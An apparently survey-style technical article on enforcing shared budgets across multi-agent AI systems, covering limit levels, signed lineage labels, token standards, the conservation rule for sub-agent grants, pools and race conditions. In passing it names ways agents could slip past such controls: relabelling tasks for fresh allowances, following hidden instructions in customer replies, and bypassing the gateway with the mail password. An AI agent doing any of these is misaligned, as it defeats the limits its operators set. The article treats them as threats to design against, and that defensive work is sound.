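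Anthropic applies the same principle to its rate limits. In its example, an organisation may send 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. If a second workspace also had a limit of 30,000, the two limits would total 60,000, but the organisation would still be limited to 40,000. One workspace using its full 30,000 in a minute could then leave the other with 10,000.

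When limits apply at several levels, a refusal should identify which one was reached. If a worker has reached its own cap, the orchestrator may be able to give the remaining customers to another worker. If the whole job has reached its cap of 500, another worker can't help, and starting one only wastes money. Docker's stop message includes the name of the setting that ended the run. Anthropic uses different codes for a spent monthly budget and an ordinary rate limit, because waiting a minute can resolve only the rate limit.

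### Matching the level to the harm

To choose a level, the company can identify which agents could together cause the harm it wants to prevent. The limit should apply at the lowest level that includes all of them. At a lower level, no single limit would cover their combined actions, and at a higher level, the limit would also stop agents that had no part in the harm.

Some harms depend on who receives the emails. A customer who gets the same apology twice has reason to complain even if the job sent only 300 emails, and no limit on total emails, at any level, would prevent this. To prevent it, the company needs every job to check a shared count of the emails sent to each customer.

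| Harm feared | Level needed | Limit in the email example | What stops at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One worker gets stuck and keeps sending | Instance | 50 emails for each worker | That worker |
| The agents together send more than the billing error calls for | Task | 500 emails for the job | All 61 instances |
| Someone repeats the job, or several jobs together flood the customers | Principal | 800 emails a week for the company | Every agent that emails on the company's behalf |
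| One customer gets the same apology twice | Principal, with a count for each customer | 1 apology for each customer | Further apologies to that customer |
| A software fault affects every company that the contractor serves | Fleet | 10,000 emails a week for the contractor | The email agents of all 40 companies |

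## Recording what each action costs and whose budget pays

Once the company has set a limit of 500 emails for the billing job, its software has to work out how much of the budget each action uses and which budget to deduct it from. If an agent emails 500 people with one call, software that counts calls will record 1 use instead of 500. If the call doesn't identify its job, the software can't deduct the emails from that job's budget.

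### Separate counts for emails, refunds and money

If the billing job also involves refunds, the company might allow 500 emails, 60 refunds, 500 changes to customer records and $3,000 in refunds. Zhu and Wang treat such a budget as a list of amounts, each with its own unit, and an action must fit within every amount it uses. An $80 refund that also updates the customer's record and sends a confirmation email uses 1 email, 1 refund, 1 record change and $80. If only $70 is left, the software refuses the refund, however many emails remain.

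Zhu and Wang don't let one amount substitute for another unless someone with the authority to do so has approved a conversion rule. Suppose the company instead used a single pool of points, with 1 point for an email and 10 for a refund. The 500 emails and 60 refunds would come to 1,100 points. Agents could then use all of them on 110 refunds or 1,100 emails, neither of which the company agreed to.

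Converting everything to money causes the same problem. An email costs almost nothing to send, so a budget of a few dollars would allow thousands. Deleting a customer record is just as cheap, which is a good reason to cap irreversible effects separately from computing cost, as *Bounded Agents* does.

The company also has to decide what happens when one amount runs out. In Ye and Tan's contracts, the whole job ends. The software could instead refuse only the actions that draw on that amount, so that agents with no refunds left could still write to customers. This is risky when actions belong together, because agents might pay refunds that nobody records if record changes run out first. The company can avoid this by treating a refund and its record change as one action, allowed only if the budget covers both.

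### Charging for the effect, whatever the route

The company wants to limit how many messages customers receive, so it should charge the budget per recipient, not per call. One call that emails 500 people uses 500 units of the budget, the same as 500 calls that email one person each. Zhu and Wang apply this rule to any bundle that a service carries out in one go. The bundle counts as a single action, but its full charge comes out of the budget.

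Copied recipients also count, as does everyone on a mailing list. If the software can't determine how many people are on a list, it can't calculate the charge before sending. Zhu and Wang require a trusted rule for the maximum charge for an action, and they don't offer a hard limit without one. An email job is therefore best set up to reject lists of unknown size.

The charge for an action should also be the same however the agent performs it. An agent might send an apology through the mail service's API (its interface for other programs), through webmail in a browser, or with a command in a shell (a text interface for running programs). A counter built into the email tool may miss two of the three. Zhu and Wang propose that all protected actions must pass through a gateway, a program that turns each request into a standard description including the kind of action, the recipient and a digital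 fingerprint of the content. Requests with the same effect then get the same description and the same charge.

The guarantee doesn't cover actions that bypass the gateway, so an agent that knows the mail password can send uncounted emails. The company should keep the password in the gateway and block other ways of sending email. Webmail is the hardest to count because the gateway may be unable to detect a click on "Send" in encrypted web traffic, so it is simpler to block webmail for agents.

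### Limits on steps are poor limits on money

Many frameworks let developers limit the number of steps or turns an agent takes, and some developers use this to control spending. Khan tested how well that works by reproducing a retry loop from the catalogue of overruns. The spending cap was $0.0054, and the step limits had values that people commonly suggest for controlling budgets. Each combination of framework and model ran ten times. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap:

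| Limit | gpt-4o-mini | claude-haiku-4-5 | llama-3.3-70b |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |

In the worst case, CrewAI spent about 7.5 cents, which was 1,395% of the cap. Its step limit never took effect because the agent finished the task within five iterations. On llama-3.3-70b, badly formed tool calls used up CrewAI's retries before the limit could take effect.

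The percentages depend on the cap, which was very small. Every average in the table would have been within a cap of ten cents. The differences between models are more informative. Under the same limit of five iterations, CrewAI spent about 17 times as much with claude-haiku-4-5 as with gpt-4o-mini, and under AutoGen's limit of four turns the ratio was 28. The price of a step varies because models have different rates and produce answers of different lengths, and because the conversation they process again at each step keeps growing.

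The frameworks' makers designed these settings to limit steps, and Khan doesn't fault them for not limiting dollars. The test included the settings because developers in the catalogue had relied on them to limit spending. Two tools that counted dollars after each call did much better, stopping at 105% to 168% of the cap. They would remove the remaining excess if they reserved the most each call could cost before making it.

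Step limits are no better at controlling how many emails an agent sends, because it may email one customer in a turn or all 500. They are still useful for stopping an agent that keeps repeating the same actions.

### Charging only for data the task hasn't already seen

Agents also read customer data, and a company may want to limit how much they obtain. Counting rows works badly for this. If each of the 12 workers opens the same list of 450 addresses, a row counter records 5,400 rows, although the workers have obtained only 450 different addresses.

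Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, describes a database gateway that charges a task only for what is new. It keeps a record of everything it has already released to the first agent on a task and to the sub-agents beneath it. The record has three parts, each with its own limit:

- the values in the answers
- the underlying data that the answers draw on
- the questions asked, including any conditions such as "department is S"

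The amount of underlying data read needs a limit because a query can average a million rows and return a single value. The number of questions also needs a limit, since even an empty answer gives the agent information.

Wu gives an example with a table of five rows, each containing an ID, a department and an amount. Three of the rows belong to department S:

| Query | Values | Underlying data | Questions |
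| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| IDs and amounts for department S | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The same IDs and the same amounts, as two queries | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two of the three rows again | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first query, limited to amounts above 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An exact repeat, by any agent on the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 7 |

The first query returns 6 values, two for each of three rows. It draws on 12 pieces of underlying data, because the gateway counts each row's existence as well as its three cells. The gateway also counts 2 questions, the condition on the department and the query as a whole. If the limits are 6 values, 12 pieces of underlying data and 7 questions, the gateway refuses a query about department T, whichever agent sends it. A row counter would have counted 11 rows for the first four queries, although they concerned the same three rows.

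This method suits reading better than sending. A second worker that reads an address the first has already read gets no new information for the job. But if it sends a customer the same apology the first one sent, the customer gets another email, so that email should also count against the email budget.

FactGate limits how many items it releases but not what an agent can infer from them. An agent can narrow down a hidden number by asking whether it is above or below some value, and Wu calculates that 64 such questions can reveal a 64-bit number. Each question counts as 2, one for the new condition and one for the query as a whole, so the 64 questions use exactly the default limit of 128. Refusals also reveal information, since each one shows that the answer would have contained too much new material. FactGate limits refusals separately for each task in the tree, with a default of 128. If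 each of the 61 instances in the billing job had its own task, together they could collect 61 × 128 = 7,808 refusals, so the total would grow with the number of instances, as it does with per-agent caps.

The precision also has drawbacks. FactGate accepted only 55% of 40 test queries that language models wrote, and in Wu's tests a query cost 22 to 144 times as much as a direct one. A company might accept that for medical or salary records, but probably not for every address lookup.

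### Following one email from the root task

To charge the right budget, the software needs a lineage identifier, a label on each action that names the task, the parent agent and the principal. In the billing job, the orchestrator starts worker 7, which starts a helper, which emails 25 customers. The labels could look like this:

| | Orchestrator | Worker 7 | Helper 7-3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Task | Billing-17 | Billing-17 | Billing-17 |
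| Principal | The company | The company | The company |
| Parent | None | Orchestrator | Worker 7 |
| Acting agent | Orchestrator | Worker 7 | Helper 7-3 |

When someone at the company approves the job, a service outside the agents creates the first label and signs it. The signature is a cryptographic code that lets anyone with the right key check who issued the label and whether it has changed. When the orchestrator starts worker 7, the software that launches agents requests a new label from the service. The service copies the task and principal from the old label, fills in the parent and acting agent, and signs the result. The service does the same when worker 7 starts the helper.

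The helper then proposes an email to 25 customers. The mail gateway checks the signature and counts the 25 emails against Billing-17's budget. This works however many agents the job has and however they are arranged, because every label in the tree names the same task. Someone can later use the parent and acting agent to find which branch sent the emails.

An agent shouldn't write its own label, even if nobody expects it to cheat. After a crash, a worker might make up a new task number for its second attempt and get a fresh allowance of 500 emails. It might also copy the wrong number from its context and charge another team's job, or follow hidden instructions in a customer's reply to use a different number. Zhu and Wang assume that agents may relabel their actions and replay old messages. In their design, agents can propose work but can't create, settle or refund budget, and the key that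 identifies each action is calculated from details such as the task, the recipient and the effect.

Some current products check only that a label exists. LiteLLM, for example, can reject calls that lack a trace identifier. It has one setting for calls that others make to an agent and another for calls that the agent makes to models and tools, and its limits on calls and dollars depend on the second. With both settings, the caller chooses the identifier, and LiteLLM accepts one like "my-session-123". A company can make this much safer by having the software that runs the agents insert the identifier and by keeping the gateway's key where the agents can't read it.

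Under FactGate's stricter rule, each sub-agent's permission includes signed identifiers for the root task and the parent task, and the gateway rechecks the whole line of ancestors at every query. The agents act for the same person throughout, and a sub-agent's limits can't exceed its parent's. Wu's prototype requires a human to approve each sub-agent's permission, so it wouldn't work unchanged for 48 helpers that start on their own.

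### What standard tokens can carry

Many companies already use signed tokens to pass identity between programs, often under a standard called OAuth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, extended OAuth to record delegation. Under its *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a token can include an "actor" field naming the program currently acting, with earlier actors nested inside it. For the helper's email, the outermost actor would be helper 7-3, with worker 7 inside it and the orchestrator inside that.

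The nested names only record earlier actors, and the IETF forbids programs from using them to decide whether to grant access. So if an orchestrator named two levels down belongs to a job with no budget left, a gateway that follows the standard can't refuse an email on that basis. The task has to be in the token's main fields, which the gateway may use.

The history also has gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard doesn't define how to preserve and check the chain when one program after another exchanges the token, and propose six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that different kinds of OAuth token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone else. Filling these gaps wouldn't by itself limit the agents because, as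 *Bounded Agents* notes, recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow what each agent in it may do.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a newer proposal, comes closer to what a budget needs. It describes short-lived signed tokens that must contain a transaction identifier and a principal. Each "trust domain", a group of systems under the same security policies, has exactly one service that issues these tokens. Programs pass the token along as they call each other, and any of them can detect a change to its contents.

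Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends the idea to chains of agents. In Raut's example, an outside assistant acting for a user calls a company's billing agent, which then needs to call another service. The first token lists the user as principal and the assistant as both the original and the current agent, with a hop count of 1. The billing agent first asks the token service for a replacement token. The token service keeps the transaction, the user and the original agent, changes the current agent to the billing agent and raises the hop count to 2. The token service must not rely on what an agent reports about itself for any field that affects authorisation.

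If an agent skips the replacement and passes on the token it received, the token names the wrong agent as the current one and the hop count is too low. Raut warns that the hop count is only a minimum unless replacement is compulsory. This would make a limit on depth unreliable, but a limit on the whole task would still hold because the received token and its replacement have the same transaction identifier.

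A company that wanted to use these tokens for the billing job would have to fill several gaps:

- **Long jobs.** A token lasts for minutes at most and belongs to one transaction, whereas a job may last for hours and involve many. The company could put its own task number, such as Billing-17, in the part of the token that holds fixed details of the transaction.
- **Scheduled jobs.** When an agent starts work by itself, the token usually names the agent as principal. A weekly limit for the company would miss its emails unless the company also recorded which agents act for it.
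- **Identical workers.** The token service may identify an agent by its registered name, so 12 workers registered under one name would look the same. The task's total would be right, but nobody could tell from the token which worker was at fault.
- **The count itself.** The token identifies the task but, as Zhu and Wang observe, carries no running balance. Some permission tokens do carry a spending ceiling, but two agents with copies of one still need a shared count.

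The proposals are also unfinished. *Transaction Tokens* is a working-group draft that reached its eleventh numbered revision in July 2026. Raut's extension is one person's draft from May 2026 and expires on 23 November 2026. For now, a company that needs labels has to build them itself, though it could copy the drafts' fields.

### When several tasks share one login

Suppose the company runs 20 tasks that send email through one service account. The mail server allows the account 2,000 emails a day, and the company expects each task to send about 100. If one faulty task sends 1,900 by noon, the other 19 have 100 left between them. The server's log lists the same sender for every email. Someone might guess which task was faulty from the text or the recipients, but that may not work if two tasks are writing to the same customers about the same error.

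Giving every agent instance its own login makes the log clearer and lets the company block one agent without stopping the rest. But if the limit still applies to each login, the total allowed grows with the number of instances, just as it does with a per-agent cap. At 100 emails a day for each login, the billing job's 61 instances could send 6,100 a day.

The company can avoid both problems by separating the login from the budget. The login gets the email past the mail server, while the label determines who pays:

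| What the counter follows | How the limit behaves | What the log identifies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One shared login | One task can use up every task's allowance | Only the login |
| A login for each instance | The limit grows with every instance | The instance |
| The task and the principal | Each task has one total, whichever login it uses | The task, the principal and the acting agent |

The agents don't need the mail password, because the gateway holds it. The gateway reads the label on each request, adds the number of recipients to the counts for Billing-17 and for the company, and sends the email if both counts are within their limits. The company can keep the server's daily limit of 2,000 as a backstop, but no longer has to use it as the budget for any one task.

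LiteLLM partly separates the two for model calls. An administrator using its API sets limits on the agent rather than on a key, which is the code the agent uses to log in. According to LiteLLM, the limits then apply across all of the agent's keys. Issuing a second key shouldn't create a second allowance, as long as calls with either key carry the same session identifier.

Forge, Gloo's platform for managing agents, attributes every usage record in two ways. It links the model call to a task, workflow, project and company objective, and also to a worker, team, department and company. A manager can therefore see what a project cost and what a team spent, even if the two overlap. However, Forge's standing budgets apply to an agent, a gateway or the whole organisation, so a company could see that a project had become expensive without having a project budget that would stop it. Project labels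 therefore have to reach the software that enforces the limit as well as the reports.

### Actions that arrive without a label

Some emails will reach the mail gateway with no label, or with one it can't verify. An agent may have dropped the label, or the sender may be an older program that has never used labels. In the billing example, invoices and password resets go through the same login as the agents' emails.

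Rejecting every unlabelled email protects the budget, and LiteLLM's settings do this for calls without a trace identifier. But if the company made the change overnight, customers might be unable to reset their passwords. Letting unlabelled emails through uncounted keeps everything working, but it lets any agent avoid the limit by omitting its label. Allowing these emails makes sense for a few days at most, while the company records which programs still need labels.

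As a compromise, the company could set a separate allowance of 100 unlabelled emails a day, which would also count towards its weekly total of 800. An agent that lost its label could then send at most 100 emails a day outside its own job's budget. The allowance has to be small, and everything without a label has to share it, so a faulty agent could still use it up early in the morning and block password reset emails.

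Guessing which task an email belongs to from its time or content is worse than any of these options, because a wrong guess uses up the budget of an unrelated task.

For this company, the best solution is to move invoices and password resets to a login that the agents can't use. The gateway can then reject every unlabelled email on the agents' login without affecting customers. When it accepts an email, it should check the label, count the email against the task's budget, and store the task number with the message. If it waited to check the label until the email left an hour-long queue, a token that lasts only minutes would have expired, and the gateway would reject an email whose label was valid when the agent sent it.

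## Splitting a budget among sub-agents or letting them share it

A label on each email shows which job's budget the email counts against, but not how many of the job's 500 emails worker 7 may send. The orchestrator can give each worker its own share of the budget or let all the workers draw from one pool.

### The conservation rule

Splitting keeps the total within the budget if every agent follows one rule: what it uses itself, plus what it grants to the agents it starts, may not exceed its own grant. For an agent with a grant of *g* that uses *s* itself and gives *k* sub-agents the grants *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, the rule is

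*s* + *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ ≤ *g*.

In the billing job, the orchestrator has a budget of 500 emails. It could keep 56 and give its 12 workers 37 each, since 56 + (12 × 37) = 500. Each worker could then keep 5 and give its 4 helpers 8 each, since 5 + (4 × 8) = 37. Together, the 61 instances can send at most 500 emails, compared with 3,050 if each had its own cap of 50.

The proof starts at the bottom of the task tree and works up. Let *T* be the total that an agent and everything beneath it use. An agent with no sub-agents uses only *s*, and the rule requires *s* ≤ *g*, so its *T* is at most *g*. Now take an agent whose sub-agents all stay within their grants, so that *T*₁ ≤ *g*₁, *T*₂ ≤ *g*₂ and so on. Then

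*T* = *s* + *T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ ≤ *s* + *g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ ≤ *g*,

and this agent's part of the tree stays within its grant too. Repeating the step layer by layer leads to the orchestrator, whose grant is the root budget. The number of agents doesn't appear in the result, so more workers or deeper layers can't raise the total. If the budget covers several resources, the same argument applies to each one.

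A budget split can easily leave out the parent's own use. Ye and Tan require the budgets of an orchestrator's workers to add up to no more than the orchestrator's budget. An orchestrator that gave away all 500 emails and then sent 20 itself would meet that requirement, but the job's total would reach 520. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, include the parent's own use in their formal rule but omit it from a summary. In their worked example, an orchestrator with 30 iterations and 100 calls divides all of them among its researcher, coder and tester. Under the formal rule, that orchestrator couldn't make any calls itself.

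The proof also requires the software to count the right amount against the budget for every action and to block any action that would break the rule. When an agent makes a grant, the software must deduct the amount from what that agent has left, so that no agent can spend it twice. Each grant must also have a single source. Zhu and Wang point out that two branches of a job may hand work to the same specialist. If both pass on a reference to the same allowance of 10 emails, the specialist has 10 emails, not 20.

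A system should also check that grants aren't negative. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for structuring the work of agents that subtracts whatever a parent agent grants a child from the parent's own budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its budget by making a negative grant. A worker with 37 emails left in its budget that granted a helper −100 would then have 37 − (−100) = 137. Version 0.0.4 fixed this, along with a fault that let runs continue after their dollar budget had run out.

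### Why limits that only shrink are not enough

Some designs use a simpler rule, under which a sub-agent's limit may not be higher than its parent's. This rule checks each sub-agent separately, so the sub-agents' combined limits can still exceed the parent's. For example, an orchestrator limited to 500 emails could give two workers limits of 300 each, which would let them send 600 in total.

The simpler rule is enough for permissions, which don't shrink with use, but not for a budget. Zhu and Wang explain that narrowing what two sub-agents may do doesn't determine which of them may use the last unit.

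#### The theorem in *Bounded Agents*

*Bounded Agents* gives each resource, such as a customer record or an email channel, a score from 0 to 1 for the damage an agent could do with it, and caps each agent's cumulative score. A child's cap can't be higher than its parent's, and the child starts with its parent's cumulative score. The paper proves that, under these rules, a child can never reach a resource that was out of its parent's reach.

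The same arithmetic applies to emails. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 500 and has sent 100, so it could send 400 more. The paper's default is to multiply the ceiling by 0.7 at each step, which gives a worker a ceiling of 350. After subtracting the inherited 100, the worker can send 250, which is less than 400, as the theorem requires. But a second worker gets the same ceiling and inherits the same 100, so it can also send 250. The total could then reach 100 + 250 + 250 = 600, above the orchestrator's ceiling of 500. With 12 workers, it could reach 3,100.

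Whether this can happen depends on where the software keeps the count. The theorem defines consumption along a single chain, from the human through the orchestrator to one sub-agent. Elsewhere, the paper describes a gateway outside the agents that holds state for the whole session. If the gateway adds both workers' emails to one session count, each email one worker sends reduces what the other may send, and the total can't pass 500. The theorem holds whether emails are counted per chain or per session, so it doesn't rule out a total of 600.

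The paper's tests don't settle the matter, because its 99 delegation scenarios follow chains of two to eight steps and the categories it lists don't include sibling agents drawing on one budget. Anyone who adopts the design should keep one count per session and test it with two workers that each try to use all of the remaining budget.

#### The ceiling in AIP tokens

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes signed tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the original issuer. In one example, an orchestrator with a budget of $5.00 passes $0.50 to a research agent, which passes $0.10 to a short-lived sub-agent. A token with a higher budget than its parent fails verification. Prakash tested 100 attempts to widen a token's authority, for instance by raising its budget, and the software rejected them all.

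However, the figure in a token is only a ceiling for that token, and the software that checks it doesn't track what the agent has spent. The orchestrator could therefore sign 20 tokens for $0.50 each, worth $10 in total, and every one would be valid. An agent could also use the same $0.50 token for several purchases before it expires.

Prakash acknowledges this and leaves the software that runs the agents to control total spending. The tokens work as designed, but the $5.00 is not a cap on the whole job. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, also starts from the point that a signed token can't enforce a shared budget by itself.

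### Checking grants before agents can use them

Talluri and colleagues' system checks the whole plan before calling a model. It chooses the agents for a coding task, maps which agent delegates to which, and adds up the budgets each parent grants. If the sum is too high for any of six resources, the system refuses the plan. If a plan gave 12 workers 45 emails each, the system would refuse it before any customer received one, because the total of 540 would exceed the parent's budget. Retries draw on the same parent's budget, so they don't increase the total.

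This works only if the plan exists before the job starts. If worker 7 can decide halfway through to start four helpers, the software has to repeat the check at that point, using worker 7's remaining budget.

The proof also assumes that each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. That works for emails, because a message to one customer always uses one email. But the number of tokens in a model's answer varies, and if the proof uses expected amounts instead of fixed ones, it guarantees only that average use stays within the budget, so a single run can still exceed it. The paper's results on choosing agents come from a simplified stand-in for real coding tasks, but the budget proof doesn't rely on them.

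#### Loans from parent to child

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for running agents. When an agent starts another, the parent lends its child "fuel", an allowance of model calls, and the system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. When the child retires, the loan returns to the parent.

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. Its budget theorem covers one batch of loans from a parent. After the batch, the children's limits plus the parent's remaining fuel can't exceed the parent's limit.

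Eisenach and colleagues say that extending the theorem to a whole run would require a further proof about later loans and returns. For example, if a worker borrows 37 calls, uses 30 and retires, only 7 should go back to the orchestrator. If the system returned all 37, the orchestrator could lend them to another worker, and the two workers could make 67 calls from an original allowance of 37. The paper doesn't report such a fault, but its theorem covers only a single batch of loans, so it can't rule the fault out.

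### When an agent uses more than its share

Ye and Tan tested their version of the conservation rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked one after another, with at most 100,000 tokens between them. The shares never added up to more than the parent's budget. But in one run, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

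The two results are compatible because the first is about what the orchestrator granted and the second is about what an agent used. Like Docker's budget feature, the software checked use only between steps, so it stopped the agent only after it had exceeded its grant. The first step of the proof above therefore fails, because it requires an agent's own use to stay within its grant.

The trial shows that software can block grants of more tokens than it has and halt an agent that has exceeded its share, but total use may still have passed 100,000 tokens. If the other two agents had shares totalling 60,000 and used them fully, that run would have reached 116,000.

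The trial also didn't test agents running in parallel. When agents work one at a time, the orchestrator can respond to an overshoot of 16,000 tokens by cutting the next agent's share. If 12 workers are running at once, they may already have used the tokens the orchestrator would need to take back.

As with Codex's threads, the possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If each of *N* agents can exceed its grant by up to *m*, the total can exceed the root budget by up to *N* × *m*. *Concordat* reduces the overshoot by capping the length of each response at the number of tokens left. An email gateway can avoid overshoot altogether because it can count the recipients before sending.

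### How large each share should be

Suppose nobody knows yet which customers the billing error affected. The orchestrator gives each of its 12 workers a region to search, and the workers email the affected customers they find. Two regions have 100 affected customers each, and the other ten have 20 each. That makes 400 customers, which is within the budget of 500.

Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a budget. In each, the orchestrator first sets aside a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, for coordination and unexpected needs.

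#### Equal shares

An equal split is the obvious choice when the orchestrator can't tell which parts will need more. If it holds back 10% of a 500-email budget as a reserve, 450 emails remain for 12 workers. Each worker gets 37, and the 6 left over from rounding go into the reserve.

Each of the ten workers in the quiet regions sends 20 emails and has 17 left, so 170 of the allowed emails go unused. The two workers in the busy regions each send 37 and run out with 63 customers left, so 126 customers get no email. The job stops at 274 emails, although it needed only 400 and the company had allowed 500.

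#### Proportional shares

In a proportional split, each worker's share depends on how much work the orchestrator expects it to have. If the orchestrator estimated the regions correctly, it would give the busy ones 112 emails each and the quiet ones 22, and every customer would get an email.

A wrong estimate can undo much of this. If the orchestrator mistakes one of the busy regions for a quiet one, the worker there can send only 28 emails, and 72 customers get none. The worker in the other busy region can send 140, which is 40 more than it needs, and each quiet region has 8 to spare. In total, 120 of the budgeted emails go unused.

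*ZEBRA* (2026) tests a more elaborate way of using estimates. A language model estimates how much each phase of a task would gain from extra money, and an algorithm calculates the split. On 150 coding tasks, with half the money that unrestricted runs spent, this method kept 94.4% of their quality, compared with 88.1% when a language model chose the split directly. The best split varied by task, with more money going to a phase that refined the answer in coding and nearly equal amounts to each phase in a question-answering task. The study covers phases of a pipeline, so its percentages don't apply to parallel workers sending emails, but it suggests that a model may be better at estimating needs than at dividing the budget itself.

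#### Negotiated shares

In a negotiated split, the workers request amounts and a coordinator decides how much each one gets, with caps to stop them from claiming too much. This would suit the billing job if the workers searched their regions and then made their requests before sending any emails, because they could ask for 100 or 20 emails based on a count of what they found.

A request made before the search would be a guess, and a language model's guess may be poor. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to give upper and lower bounds on the budget it still needed, and warn if it probably couldn't finish. The correlation between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35, so a more capable model won't necessarily make better requests.

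#### Reserves and returned shares

The reserve can cover part of a bad split. If the orchestrator gives its 56 spare emails to the two busy workers, the number of customers without an email falls from 126 to 70.

Returning unused shares helps more. Under Ye and Tan's scheme, new grants can draw on the reserve plus whatever the finished agents didn't use. Once the ten quiet workers finish, the orchestrator has 56 + 170 = 226 emails to give out. The busy workers need 126 of them, so every customer gets an email and 100 remain.

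The returns have to arrive in time. If the busy workers use up their shares in ten minutes and the quiet ones take an hour, the busy workers must wait or stop with their lists unfinished. The software also has to end a worker's right to send before it gives that worker's share to another, or both could send emails from the same allowance. This is harder if the first worker has crashed.

### A shared pool

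A shared budget doesn't require an estimate of how many emails each worker will need. If 12 workers share a budget of 500 emails, two busy workers can send 100 each and the other ten can send 20 each, with 100 left over.

The weakness of a shared pool is that one stuck worker can send all 500 before the others have finished searching. A pool also works only if the software handles simultaneous withdrawals correctly. A worker that can't reach the shared count has to stop, whereas it could continue if it had its own share.

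A pool has another advantage when the work comes in large pieces. In an experiment by Khan, three sub-agents each wanted to make one model call. The software required 31 units of budget for each call in case it was expensive, although the calls actually cost 23. The results depended on how the sub-agents received the budget:

| Budget | Arrangement | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
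| 60 | Equal shares of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Pool that handles one withdrawal at a time | 1 | 23 |
| 100 | Equal shares of 33 | 3 | 69 |

A sub-agent with a share of 20 couldn't start any call, because each call needed at least 31 available. The shared pool had room for one sub-agent but not two at once, which would have required 31 + 31 = 62. The second could have run after the first finished, because the first call used only 23, and 23 + 31 = 54.

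Khan ran each arrangement 30 times, but at a setting that made the model's answers nearly identical, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how often a split would block real work. The same problem could occur in the billing job if a worker with 37 emails in its budget tried to send one message to 40 customers. The gateway would have to refuse the message, even if other workers had plenty of emails left.

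### A guaranteed minimum and a ceiling

A system can combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cap for each sub-agent and a budget for the whole group, which the orchestrator distributes. When the group's budget runs out, the orchestrator should stop the remaining agents and use the results it already has. For the billing job, that would leave some customers without an email, so a guaranteed minimum for each worker is worth adding.

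Suppose every worker has a minimum of 20 emails and a ceiling of 120, and the orchestrator sends none itself. The minimums take up 12 × 20 = 240 emails, which leaves 260 for the workers to share. The gateway allows a worker to send another email if the worker has sent fewer than 120 and

*U* + *R* + 1 ≤ 500,

where *U* is the number of emails that the job has sent and *R* is the unused part of the other workers' minimums. A worker that hasn't used up its own minimum always passes this test, because the gateway has kept room for its emails.

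In the example, the two busy workers each use their minimum of 20 and take 80 from the shared part, and all 400 emails go out. If a quiet worker gets stuck, it stops at 120, having taken 100 from the shared part. The shared part still has the 160 that the two busy workers need. The job uses its full 500 emails, but every customer on the other workers' lists still gets one. With two stuck workers, the busy ones would be 100 emails short.

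The minimum and the ceiling determine how the scheme behaves. Raising the minimum to 41 would commit 492 of the 500 emails, which is almost an equal split. A minimum of 0 and a ceiling of 500 would make it a plain pool.

Starting more agents must not push the total of their minimums above the budget. A thirteenth worker can have a minimum of 20 actions only if at least 20 remain in the shared part. Helpers should share the minimum and ceiling of the worker that started them, because separate ceilings would add up like any other per-agent caps.

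The table compares the schemes when two regions need 100 emails and ten need 20. The third column gives the most that one worker in a quiet region could send if it got stuck:

| Scheme | Emails sent, out of 400 needed | Most from one stuck worker | What has to go right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Equal shares | 274 | 37 | The regions need similar numbers |
| Equal shares, with unused emails returned | 400 | 37 | Quiet workers finish in time, and the stuck one gets no extra emails |
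| Proportional shares | 400 | 22 | The estimates are accurate |
| Shared pool | 400 | 500 | No worker gets stuck |
| Minimum of 20 and ceiling of 120 | 400 | 120 | At most one worker gets stuck |

For a job where the workers have to find the customers themselves, the mixed scheme is the best choice, because it needs no accurate forecast and a single fault can't use up the budget. If the orchestrator already has the full list, it can do better by giving each worker exactly as many emails as there are customers in its part and keeping the other 100 in reserve. A stuck worker in a quiet region could then send only 20 emails.

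## Stopping parallel agents from spending the same allowance twice

A shared count keeps the billing job to 500 emails only if it stays correct when several workers use it at once. Suppose the job has sent 490 emails, and 12 workers each want to email 5 more customers. Each worker's software reads the count, calculates that 10 emails are left and allows the worker to send 5. If all 12 read the count before any of them records a send, they send 60 emails and the total reaches 550.

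Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on timing. Each check was correct when the software made it, but out of date by the time the worker acted on it. The final count may also be wrong. If each worker adds 5 to the current count, it ends at 550. If each instead adds 5 to the number it read earlier and writes back the result, they all write 495, and the software would let another worker send 5 more.

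Agents are especially prone to this because they are slow. An ordinary program might check a balance and update it within a millisecond. An agent might check the count of emails sent, take half a minute to write its own, and update the count only after sending them. Any other worker that checks during that half minute sees the old count.

### Reserving emails before sending them

The gateway can prevent the race by setting emails aside before a worker sends them. It keeps two numbers, the emails sent (*S*) and the emails reserved but not yet sent (*P*). With a budget of *B*, it grants a request for *m* emails only if

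*S* + *P* + *m* ≤ *B*.

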